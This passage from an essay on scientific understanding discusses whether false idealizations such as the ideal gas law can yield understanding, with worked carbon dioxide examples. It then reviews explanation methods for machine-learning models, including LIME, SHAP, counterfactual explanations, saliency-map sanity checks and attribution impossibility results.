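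Pritchard answered that scientists can use an idealization without believing it. A physicist can reason as if gas molecules exerted no forces on one another while knowing that they do. A physicist who believed the assumption would understand gases worse. Elgin agrees, and distinguishes accepting a statement for a purpose from believing it.

This protects a factivist who only cares about beliefs, since the physicist's beliefs may all be true. It doesn't explain what role the false statement plays in the physicist's reasoning, or whether the physicist would understand gases just as well without it.

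### One mole of carbon dioxide in two containers

The main example both sides have used is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount in moles, T the temperature and R a constant.

For one mole of carbon dioxide (about 44 grams) at 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, nRT is about 24.6 litre-atmospheres. In a 24.6-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 / 24.6 = 1.000 atmosphere. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the law gives 24.6 / 0.5, or about 49.2 atmospheres.

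The van der Waals equation corrects the law in two ways:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an²/V²

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, which leaves them less room to move and raises the pressure. The constant a accounts for the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 and a is about 3.59 in these units.

| Pressure in atmospheres | 24.6 litres | 0.5 litres |
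|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 1.000 | 49.23 |
| Correction for the molecules' size | +0.002 | +4.60 |
| Correction for their attraction | −0.006 | −14.36 |
| Van der Waals equation | 0.996 | 39.47 |

The van der Waals equation is itself an approximation, but it is close enough here to serve as a check. The ideal law is off by 0.4 percent in the large container and gives a pressure about 25 percent too high in the small one.

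The ideal gas law doesn't mention molecules, so none of this yet involves a falsehood about them. Doyle and colleagues think that Elgin and her critics talked past each other by overlooking the difference between the object of understanding and its basis. Here the object is the law, and the basis is the set of assumptions that let physicists see why the law holds, including the false one about molecules.

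Physicists derive the law by adding up all the states a gas can be in, each weighted by how probable it is at a given temperature. This sum is the partition function:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. Now suppose that the molecules don't interact. The energy of each one then doesn't depend on where the others are, so the huge sum splits into N identical factors, one for each molecule. Each factor is proportional to V, because a container twice as large offers a molecule twice as many places to be. This gives

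Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ / N!

where f(T) depends only on the temperature. The pressure equals kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. That logarithm is N ln V plus terms without V, so its rate of change is N/V, and P = NkT/V. Since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law.

Without the assumption that molecules don't interact, the simple factor Vᴺ becomes a sum over the positions of all the molecules at once, and the derivation can't continue. The assumption is false for every real gas. It even conflicts with the rest of the theory, because molecules must interact for a gas to settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure.

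### What the false assumption contributes

Mizrahi and John Greco answer that the assumption is approximately true and that this is enough. Greco compares it to saying that it is three o'clock at 3:01. Doyle and colleagues see no similarly small error in the assumption, since it isn't true that only a few molecules interact. They may be too strict. Molecules in the large container are further apart and attract one another more weakly, so "no attraction" is closer to the truth there than in the small one. But an approximately true statement is still false, and it remains open whether a more accurate one would do better.

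When physicists explain Boyle's law (the rule that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature), they may set the forces between molecules to zero. Strevens takes this to mean that the forces make no difference to whether the law holds approximately. On his reading, the idealization conveys a truth about which factors matter to the law, even though it looks like a false claim about molecules.

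Strevens's reading works well for the large container, because the forces change the pressure by less than one percent and so make no difference to a law that only has to hold approximately. In the small container, the attraction lowers the pressure by more than 14 atmospheres, so it would be false to say that it makes no difference. The physicist writes down the same assumption in both cases. Strevens takes it to mean that the forces make no difference, but a reader has to know how dense the gas is to tell whether that is true.

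A less obvious difficulty arises when two large corrections nearly cancel. If we heat the half litre of gas to 1,025 kelvin, the ideal law gives 168.2 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation 169.6. They agree to within one percent because the molecules' size adds 15.7 atmospheres and their attraction removes 14.4. A student who concluded that attraction makes no difference to the pressure would be badly wrong. Strevens could say that size and attraction together make almost no difference, which is true, but the student would need the corrected equation to find that out.

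Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, draw a more radical conclusion. They argue that the false part of an idealization is merely convenient, because it makes calculations easier and draws attention to certain features. Whatever helps people understand comes from the parts that are approximately true. To show this for gases, they use a more accurate formula, the virial expansion:

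PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B stands for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on. When the volume is large, the terms after the 1 become tiny, leaving the ideal gas law. Physicists can therefore learn that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas without pretending that there are none.

With the constants above, B is about −0.103 litres for our mole of gas at 300 kelvin, so B/V is about −0.004 in the large container and −0.206 in the small one. The physicist can tell from these two numbers, but not from the false assumption, where the forces matter and by how much. The example favours Sullivan and Khalifa on this point.

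Doyle and colleagues had already considered this derivation and didn't think it gives better understanding overall. It shows more clearly why interactions drop out, but the derivation without interactions shows more vividly that they do and takes far less calculation. They add that getting from the virial expansion to the ideal gas law requires an idealization of its own, since the volume and the number of molecules must both go to infinity while the density stays fixed. John Norton denies that this limit is an idealization, and Doyle and colleagues leave that dispute open.

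Their other main example is liquid helium. If physicists treat it as a gas of particles that don't interact, quantum theory predicts that it will change into a new state at 3.3 kelvin. Real helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin. The assumption is far from true of a liquid and the predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model correctly predicts that a transition occurs. Doyle and colleagues say that a more accurate starting point doesn't entail this prediction. If they are right, helium is a harder case than carbon dioxide for Sullivan and Khalifa, whose argument depends on an accurate replacement that yields everything the idealization did.

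Kareem Khalifa, an author of both papers, notes in the later one that he has given up the earlier one's assumption that easier calculation and greater salience have epistemic value, meaning value for getting at the truth or understanding it. He and Sullivan point out that propaganda can be salient too. They also imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. If anything that helps somebody reach a truth has epistemic value, then this silly story does too.

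The story helps only those peculiar people, though, whereas pretending that molecules don't interact helps nearly everyone who learns physics. Friedman had already argued that the same things can be comprehensible to a large class of people. Sullivan and Khalifa show that the falsehood isn't needed as evidence for anything, but people may still need it for grasp. Whether that is "mere convenience" depends on how much grasp matters to understanding.

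Insa Lawler and Collin Rice offer factivists ways to give idealizations a larger role. Lawler holds that an idealization can enable people to understand something without being part of what they understand. The physicist uses the false assumption to reach the gas law, but the content of the resulting understanding can still be entirely true. Rice suggests that people can use inaccurate models to extract true information about what is possible and necessary, such as how a gas would behave in other conditions.

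Lawler's distinction fits the large container well, since the physicist can drop the assumption after the derivation and keep the law. It fits less well if someone asks why the law holds, because the assumption is then a step in the answer. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, raises a problem for any view that measures understanding only by the truths people extract. A farmer could learn what would happen to his plants if he soaked them in coffee for three days and sent them into orbit around Mars. He would learn another truth about possible plants without understanding his own any better. Rice allows that some truths matter more than others in a given context, but then truth alone doesn't determine how well somebody understands.

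### Falsehoods that reveal a pattern

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Angela Potochnik asks what idealizations achieve by being false. She thinks factivists approach the question backwards by trying to show that explanations can use idealizations and still be true. "Veritism" is her word for the view that genuine explanations must be true. Any event depends on many factors. To understand it, people look for a pattern, often causal, that shows how it depends on the few factors they care about. A fully accurate description would include so much detail that the pattern would be hard to see.

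Biologists and political scientists, for example, both use game theory to explain cooperation. The biologists assume that a strategy spreads in a population exactly to the degree that it succeeds, which ignores how organisms inherit traits. If they include the genetics, they get a more accurate account of one species but miss a pattern that also covers bacteria and governments. Potochnik therefore objects to calling the assumption a mere aid. By describing inheritance as simpler than it is, biologists convey that its details don't stop the species from fitting the pattern.

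She argues that her view makes better sense of how scientists behave. They still use the ideal gas law when the van der Waals equation is available, and they keep several accounts of the same phenomenon without trying to merge them. Their explanations also depend on what they want to know. After a wildfire in North America, mountain bluebirds settle first, and more aggressive Western bluebirds later displace them. A researcher who asks why some Western bluebirds move and others stay will simplify different things from one who asks why they are so aggressive.

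Sullivan and Khalifa can account for much of this, since people also keep tools because they are convenient. The biologists' message about inheritance resembles Strevens's message about forces, so it can also be false. Potochnik admits that a determined veritist can accommodate all her examples, for instance by saying that explanations are true of patterns rather than of the phenomena that roughly fit them. She replies that people want to explain the phenomena, and that no real gas consists of points that don't interact.

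She still expects some accuracy. In her terms, the ideal gas law is an idealized representation and should be approximately true of the gases it explains, while the assumption about molecules is an idealization and need not be. Khalifa, who requires an approximately true explanation, could accept nearly all of this. They disagree mainly about whether suiting human minds can make something valuable for understanding.

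### Effectiveness in place of truth

In 2017, De Regt and Victor Gijsbers went further and argued that people can gain understanding from wildly false theories. They proposed replacing the requirement of truth with one of effectiveness. A theory or model is effective if it reliably leads to scientific success, such as correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research.

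The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. Søndergaard reports that de Regt and Gijsbers compare a theory that works in only one percent of cases, and happens to be used in one of them, to a stopped clock that someone checks at the right time. They also count only scientific success, to exclude cases like Trofim Lysenko's. His theory of heredity flourished in the Soviet Union while the authorities imprisoned and even killed Darwinian geneticists. The theory served its supporters' careers very well, but nobody should say that it gave them more understanding than Darwin's. Søndergaard thinks this restriction is unnecessary because the political climate, not the theory's content, produced that success.

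One of their main examples is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. According to the theory that replaced this one, burning things take up oxygen. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, reply that the understanding people gain from a false theory need not be false, because a skilled scientist may extract the true parts and believe only those. They find some truth even in the phlogiston theory. A burning substance gives up some of its electrons to the oxygen, so the theory was on the right track in saying that something is lost.

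This reply works well for a chemist today, who knows which parts of the theory to keep. Eighteenth-century chemists knew nothing of electrons and believed the whole theory, and Hubert and Malfatti acknowledge that extracting the truth is hard without hindsight. So if those chemists understood combustion at all, they did so with a false central belief, as Elgin's second-grader does with evolution. Effectiveness alone is also an awkward standard, because most people would say that chemists understood combustion better once they knew oxygen's role in it.

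### Accuracy and intelligibility as separate dimensions

In the same year, Wilkenfeld proposed that philosophers stop choosing between the two standards. He holds that we can judge the quality of someone's understanding on at least two independent scales, a view he calls Multiple Understanding Dimensions. Representational accuracy is how closely the person's representation of the world matches it. Intelligibility is what that representation enables the person to do, such as make good inferences. Context determines how much weight each scale gets.

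Wilkenfeld argued for a separate scale of accuracy by returning to Copernicus. When Copernicus first proposed that the earth goes round the sun, his model predicted the planets' positions less well than Ptolemy's older, earth-centred one. Astronomers of the time could do little with either model except predict. If understanding were only a matter of what people can do, Ptolemy's followers would have understood the planets' apparent backward motion better than the Copernicans did. He finds this hard to believe, since the Copernicans had the sun in the right place.

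If truth and intelligibility are both necessary for understanding, someone has to decide how much error is too much, such as whether the ideal gas law is still good enough for the half litre of carbon dioxide, where it is 25 percent off. On Wilkenfeld's view, the law simply scores lower on accuracy there than in the large container, while a long virial expansion scores high on accuracy and low on intelligibility. An engineer deciding how thick to make a gas cylinder will care more about accuracy, while a teacher who wants a class to see why squeezing a gas raises its pressure will care more about intelligibility.

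This describes the conflict well but doesn't resolve it. When one account is more accurate and another more intelligible, we can't rank them overall until somebody decides how much weight to give each scale. It is also unclear how to treat a score near zero. The owner of the burned house who tells a clear, detailed but false story about an arsonist seems to have no understanding of the fire, rather than understanding that is poor in one respect. Each scale could have a minimum, like the one Räz sets for explanations, with degrees of understanding above it. This would fit both the house fire and the gas, though people may still disagree about where to set the minimum.

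Hubert and Malfatti add three dimensions to Wilkenfeld's two and ask what it would take to understand something ideally. They list five necessary conditions:

1. The person's theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough.
2. The theory is intelligible to the person.
3. The person can extract enough truths from it.
4. The person has reasonable grounds to endorse it.
5. It fits with the rest of what the person believes and accepts.

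The first condition applies to the theory and the third to the person, so a physicist can believe only true things on the basis of an idealized model. The example for the fourth condition is a doctor who correctly diagnosed a seasonal cold in January 2020. Hours earlier, the World Health Organization had warned physicians that a much more dangerous infection could cause the same symptoms, but the doctor missed the warning because the Wi-Fi was down. The doctor had been careful, but the diagnosis was less well supported than it seemed.

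The fifth condition is more doubtful. Einstein knew quantum mechanics extremely well and was troubled that it seemed to conflict with the rest of physics. Colleagues who noticed no conflict would score higher on this condition. Hubert and Malfatti suggest that Einstein may still have understood the theory better overall because he saw its shortcomings. That is plausible, but it means a lower score on one of their conditions can be a sign of better understanding.

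All five conditions come in degrees, so someone can fall short of the ideal and still have some understanding. Hubert and Malfatti leave open how to compare people who fall short in different ways, and Wilkenfeld's view is also incomplete on this point.

Søndergaard wants to go back to a single scale. He keeps Wilkenfeld's intelligibility under the name "usability" and drops accuracy as a separate standard. Usability has three parts: how easily a person can work with a representation, how reliably they succeed with it, and how wide a range of tasks it covers. In his view, accuracy matters because it usually makes people more reliable at more tasks.

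This view handles the house fire case surprisingly well. An owner who believes an arsonist set the fire will install cameras in the new house and hire the same electrician. The belief is useless for preventing another fire, so Søndergaard can say that the owner lacks understanding without making truth a separate requirement. He can also explain why some truths add nothing to our understanding. If your daughter is four, her age to the seventh power is 16,384, but knowing this doesn't help you understand her.

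Copernicus is the difficult case for Søndergaard. His first answer is to accept that the early Copernicans understood the planets less well, and that their theory set understanding back temporarily but improved it in the long run. For readers who disagree, he offers two weaker versions of his claim. The first is that accuracy eventually makes people more capable, and the second is that it usually does. These are easier to defend, but they come close to conceding Wilkenfeld's point. If Copernicus understood the planets better in 1543 because of abilities that other people acquired decades later, then something other than his own abilities made his understanding better at the time, and the obvious candidate is that he was right about the sun.

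Wilkenfeld and Søndergaard would clearly disagree if two people could do exactly the same things with their representations in every situation, but only one representation was accurate. Wilkenfeld would say that the person with the accurate one understands better, and Søndergaard would have to say that both understand equally well. Such cases are probably rare, because errors tend to show up when people try something new. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which it could not do in Ptolemy's arrangement. Until then, Ptolemy's followers could not have discovered this error by using their model. Someone who can test a representation in only a few situations therefore has reason to check its accuracy separately, even if Søndergaard is right about why accuracy matters.

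## Methods that simplify a model to explain one output, from 2016 onwards

Since 2016, several methods that simplify a trained model to explain one of its outputs have come into wide use. They are post hoc, meaning that they produce an explanation after the model has given its output, by a procedure separate from the model's own computation. Most of them produce an attribution, a list of the inputs with a number for how much each one contributed to the output. Users can look for errors in a simplified account straight away by running the model on other inputs and comparing its outputs with the account's predictions.

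### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a simple surrogate model that only has to imitate the original locally, for inputs similar to the one being explained. LIME works with any kind of model because it needs only the model's outputs.

Suppose a classifier has labelled an online post as being about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME then goes through these steps:

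1. Describe the post in terms a person can read, as a list of ones and zeros for which words are present. (For a photograph, patches of similar neighbouring pixels take the place of words.)
2. Delete words at random to make several thousand altered copies of the post.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original post.
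5. Pick a small number of words, K, and fit a linear model to the recorded outputs using only those words.
6. Show the user the K words and their weights in the linear model.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), over all g in G

Here f is the classifier, x is the post and G is a family of simple models. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g that makes the sum as small as possible. The first term measures how badly g disagrees with f near x:

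L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and π_x(z) is the weight from step 4. The second term, Ω(g), measures how complex g is.

This formula captures the conflict between truth and graspability. L is small when fidelity is high, meaning that the surrogate's outputs closely match the model's, and Ω is small when a person can grasp the surrogate. Adding a few hundred words to the surrogate g would usually lower L but raise Ω.

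In practice LIME sets a fixed limit on complexity instead of balancing the two terms. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for any surrogate with up to K words and to infinity for anything longer, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much a user can grasp. They used ten words in their simulations and either six or ten in their experiments with people, and left the choice of K to later research. They also accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Räz rejected that description as an answer because nobody could grasp it.

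The post about atheism comes from an example by Ribeiro and colleagues in which LIME worked well. The classifier was right about 94% of the held-out test posts, but LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When they ran the classifier on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. The explanation left out nearly everything about the classifier, but what it included was true, important and easy to check.

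"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tests it on classifiers whose workings were known. The paper uses two kinds of readable model, trained on book and DVD reviews and limited to at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME's lists included over 90% of the words a model used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but only for readable models, which hardly need explaining. It also doesn't show whether LIME's weights convey how the words work together.

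LIME can fail in ways that a larger K wouldn't fix. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no list of patches can express that, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. A linear surrogate will also fit badly if the model's output bends sharply even close to x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user. They considered LIME fairly robust to the random sampling in step 2, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists that sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

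### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if its input is present and 0 if it is missing. The base value φ₀ is the expected output when no inputs are known, and each other φ is the credit given to one input.

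Lundberg and Lee required the credits to have three properties. Local accuracy means that the credits and the base value add up exactly to the model's output. Missingness means that a missing input gets no credit. Consistency means that if an input contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever the other inputs are, its credit is not lower in the second. The only credits with all three properties are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what players in a game win together. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

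To find an input's Shapley value, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when this input's turn comes, and average the change over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S runs over all groups of inputs other than i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S.

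For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. For the applicant with 37 points in the invented points system from the first section, that gives −12 for length of residence, −6 for income and −7 for missed payments. These add up to −25, the difference between the applicant's total and the average of 62 among all applicants. A lender using one of the CFPB's two accepted methods would compute the same shortfalls, so for this model SHAP gives the same true statements as an existing practice.

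Other models are harder. There are over a billion ways to split thirty inputs into known and unknown. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of inputs grows. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer approximations, some of which assume that the inputs are independent or that the model is linear. One of the approximations, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with particular weights and Ω set to zero. SHAP itself does not limit the length of the list, so a form with thirty entries can get thirty numbers.

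Assuming that inputs are independent can distort the result. The software then fills in the "unknown" entries with values from other applicants, and may run the model on a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. If it instead uses only values that fit the known entries, it can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the output equals a, which is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, and that b always has the same value as a although the model never uses it. For someone whose a and b are both 1, learning either value raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

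### Three wrong formulas and a short true rule

Consider a lending model with two yes-or-no inputs and invented numbers. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady job, let b be 1 if they have a guarantor, and let the output be a probability of repayment:

f(a, b) = 0.2 + 0.5ab

The model outputs 0.7 for an applicant with both a job and a guarantor, and 0.2 for everyone else. To explain the output for an applicant with both, we use an applicant with neither as the baseline. If we reveal the job first, the output stays at 0.2, so the job adds nothing. If we reveal it second, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so the job adds 0.5. The job's Shapley value is the average, 0.25, and by symmetry the guarantor also gets 0.25.

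These numbers are correct as averages over the two orders, and they add up to the output as required, since 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.7. But an applicant who sees +0.25 for having a job will probably conclude that losing the job would lower the output to 0.45, when it would lower it to 0.2.

A surrogate of the LIME type has the same difficulty. If all four possible inputs get equal weight, the best-fitting additive formula is 0.075 + 0.25a + 0.25b. It is wrong by 0.125 for every applicant, yet its R², the share of the variation in the outputs that it accounts for, is 2/3. If the applicant with neither feature instead gets almost no weight, as the least similar to the one being explained, the formula approaches −0.3 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

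| Applicant has | Model | Equal weights | Weight on similar applicants | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| job only | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| guarantor only | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| both | 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The formula with weight on similar applicants gives the correct probability when the applicant loses only the job or only the guarantor, but a negative probability when the applicant loses both. The Shapley formula is correct for losing both but not for losing only one. No additive formula can match the model on all four rows, because it has to add the same amount for the job with or without a guarantor, while the model adds 0.5 with a guarantor and nothing without one.

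A Shapley value can even show the wrong direction for the effect of changing an input. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom gets a Shapley value of +1 (the average of +5 and −3), even though curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the score, the most common answer agreed with SHAP, which they counted in its favour. That agreement shows that people find the division fair, but it doesn't help anyone predict how the score will change if the fever is cured.

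The lending example does not require a choice between truth and graspability. The rule "0.7 with both a job and a guarantor, otherwise 0.2" is exact, and shorter than any of the additive formulas. The error comes from choosing an additive form for the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues allow G to contain decision trees or lists of rules, and a tree with two tests would reproduce this model perfectly, but they used linear surrogates in their experiments.

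But a different form won't always help. A table for thirty yes-or-no inputs has 1,073,741,824 rows. If the output is also yes or no, the table takes one bit per row, or about 134 million bytes. Most functions of this kind have no noticeably shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Fewer than one in a thousand could be described in twenty bits fewer than the table. For most of these functions, any description short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything or be wrong somewhere.

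Trained models lie between these extremes. A network's parameters describe its function, often in far less space than a billion rows, so the function isn't arbitrary. But an applicant can't use a description with a million parameters, and we can't tell from the network's size whether the function also has a description as short as the rule about jobs and guarantors. Someone has to look for one, and a method that searches only additive formulas won't find it.

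### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant can also avoid the question of form by asking only which changes would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people, for example, that the bank refused them a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered them one if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the values of some inputs, and other values that would have led to a different output with everything else unchanged. Ideally it describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that gives the desired result.

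Wachter and colleagues leave out the model's internal logic because they think it is extremely hard to convey to a layperson. Instead, they explain how the output depends on facts about the applicant. Such an explanation can be exactly true however complicated the model is, like the bank's sentence about the missed payment in the first section. For the two-input model, it is true that the output would be 0.2 without the job, whereas the Shapley value was misleading.

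Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so the explainer still has to choose among them. The applicant with 37 points needs 50. An extra 26,000 of income would be enough, as would five more years at the same address or a record without the missed payment. Which change is smallest depends on how one compares money with years. Wachter and colleagues don't settle on a measure of distance. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change, since this applicant, for example, can't undo a missed payment.

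Being free to choose which counterfactual to give also makes it possible to mislead people with true statements. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have been approved if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for a smaller loan. The lender doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

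Each counterfactual also covers very little. An applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor may hear, correctly, that getting a job would make no difference, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores jobs. Only a statement about changing both inputs would correct that mistake. With thirty inputs there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a list that covers combinations soon becomes too long to read.

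### Saliency maps and networks that have learned nothing

For images, the most common explanations are saliency maps, which colour each pixel according to how much it counted towards the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. If we let a and b take values between 0 and 1 in the lending formula, the gradient for an applicant with both is 0.5 for each input, which is true of small changes. For an applicant with neither, both gradients are zero, which is also true but doesn't show that having both raises the output by 0.5.

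Raw gradients often look like noise, so researchers have developed variants that produce clearer pictures or cover larger changes:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.
- Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the brightness of its pixel.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual one. For the lending formula it gives 0.25 each, the same as the Shapley values.
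- GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer of the network and yields a coarser map.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and sets negative values to zero on the way. This deliberately distorts the gradient, so it is an idealization.

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned parameters of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the layers nearest the output. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A fully randomised network recognises nothing, so a map that explains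 recognition ought to change a great deal.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's layers. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network they randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still looked right after several stages, because a person could make out the bird and the ranking of pixels by the size of their values stayed similar. But the maps had lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the output. When the ranking included the signs of the values, its correlation with the original dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

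In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, so a viewer could easily take its map for a sensible explanation.

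Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Such maps are plausible, meaning that they convince the viewer, because they outline the object the viewer was already looking at.

How a method does on this test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the object that mattered to each network and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Its maps can therefore carry information about a network, but on other images the method may still give a convincing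 map of a network that has learned nothing, and a user may not know which case applies.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, finds that randomising the parameters changes the maps considerably, and concludes that the maps show what the model really sees. This conclusion is too strong, because a map that depends on the parameters could still highlight the wrong pixels. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a way to rule methods out.

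### When the methods disagree

In many applications nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers have also checked whether the methods at least agree with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

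Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. They measured, among other things, how many of the inputs ranked as most important were shared by two methods, and whether both methods ranked those inputs in the same order.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 7 inputs | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposed rankings for several defendants |
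| Loan applicants, 20 inputs | stronger disagreement than for the defendants |
| News articles, with words as inputs | for most pairs, under 10% of the top 11 words matched in rank |
| Photographs, by patches | LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

It would be easy to conclude that most of these explanations must be false. Krishna and colleagues do suggest that more complex models may lead different methods to "differently false explanations". But methods can disagree completely about a model that everyone understands. For the points system and the applicant with 37 points, three of the methods give these numbers:

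| Method | Residence | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 per year | 0.5 per thousand | −15 per payment |
| Gradient times input | 12 | 20 | −15 |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | −12 | −6 | −7 |

Missed payments come first under the gradient, income under gradient times input, and length of residence under SHAP. Residence even changes sign. All nine numbers are true. The gradient answers what one more unit would do, gradient times input answers how many points an entry contributed, and SHAP answers how the applicant differs from the average. (Measuring residence in months would shrink its gradient to 0.25 without changing anything about the lender.)

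The results of Krishna and colleagues partly fit this pattern. On the defendants' data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed. The study's measurements can't distinguish this harmless kind of disagreement from error. Such disagreement becomes harmful when people treat the methods as competing answers to the same question. Nearly all the data scientists knew that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most.

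### What nobody can infer from an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients may be no more useful than random guessing for answering some questions. Two invented lending models, each with income in thousands as its only input, show why. The baseline income is 0, and the applicant earns 40.

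- The first model starts at 0.3 and rises steadily by 0.005 for each thousand, so the applicant gets 0.5.
- The second also starts at 0.3, climbs to 0.6 at an income of 30 and then falls by 0.01 for each thousand, so the applicant also gets 0.5.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give income an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models. A small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, but nobody could tell from the attribution which model was which.

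The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would have for its own function alone. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must contain functions with bends like those above. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions, but linear models can't.

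Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the rule's lowest success rate among models whose output rises and its lowest among models whose output falls. For a complete and linear method, these two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution also gives a total of 1, since the guess is right half the time in each case.

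Completeness is essentially what Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. It makes the numbers add up, but doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. To add up, the attribution has to include what the model does as far away as the baseline, and this can obscure what it does near the applicant. The plain gradient need not satisfy completeness, but it correctly describes the effects of very small changes.

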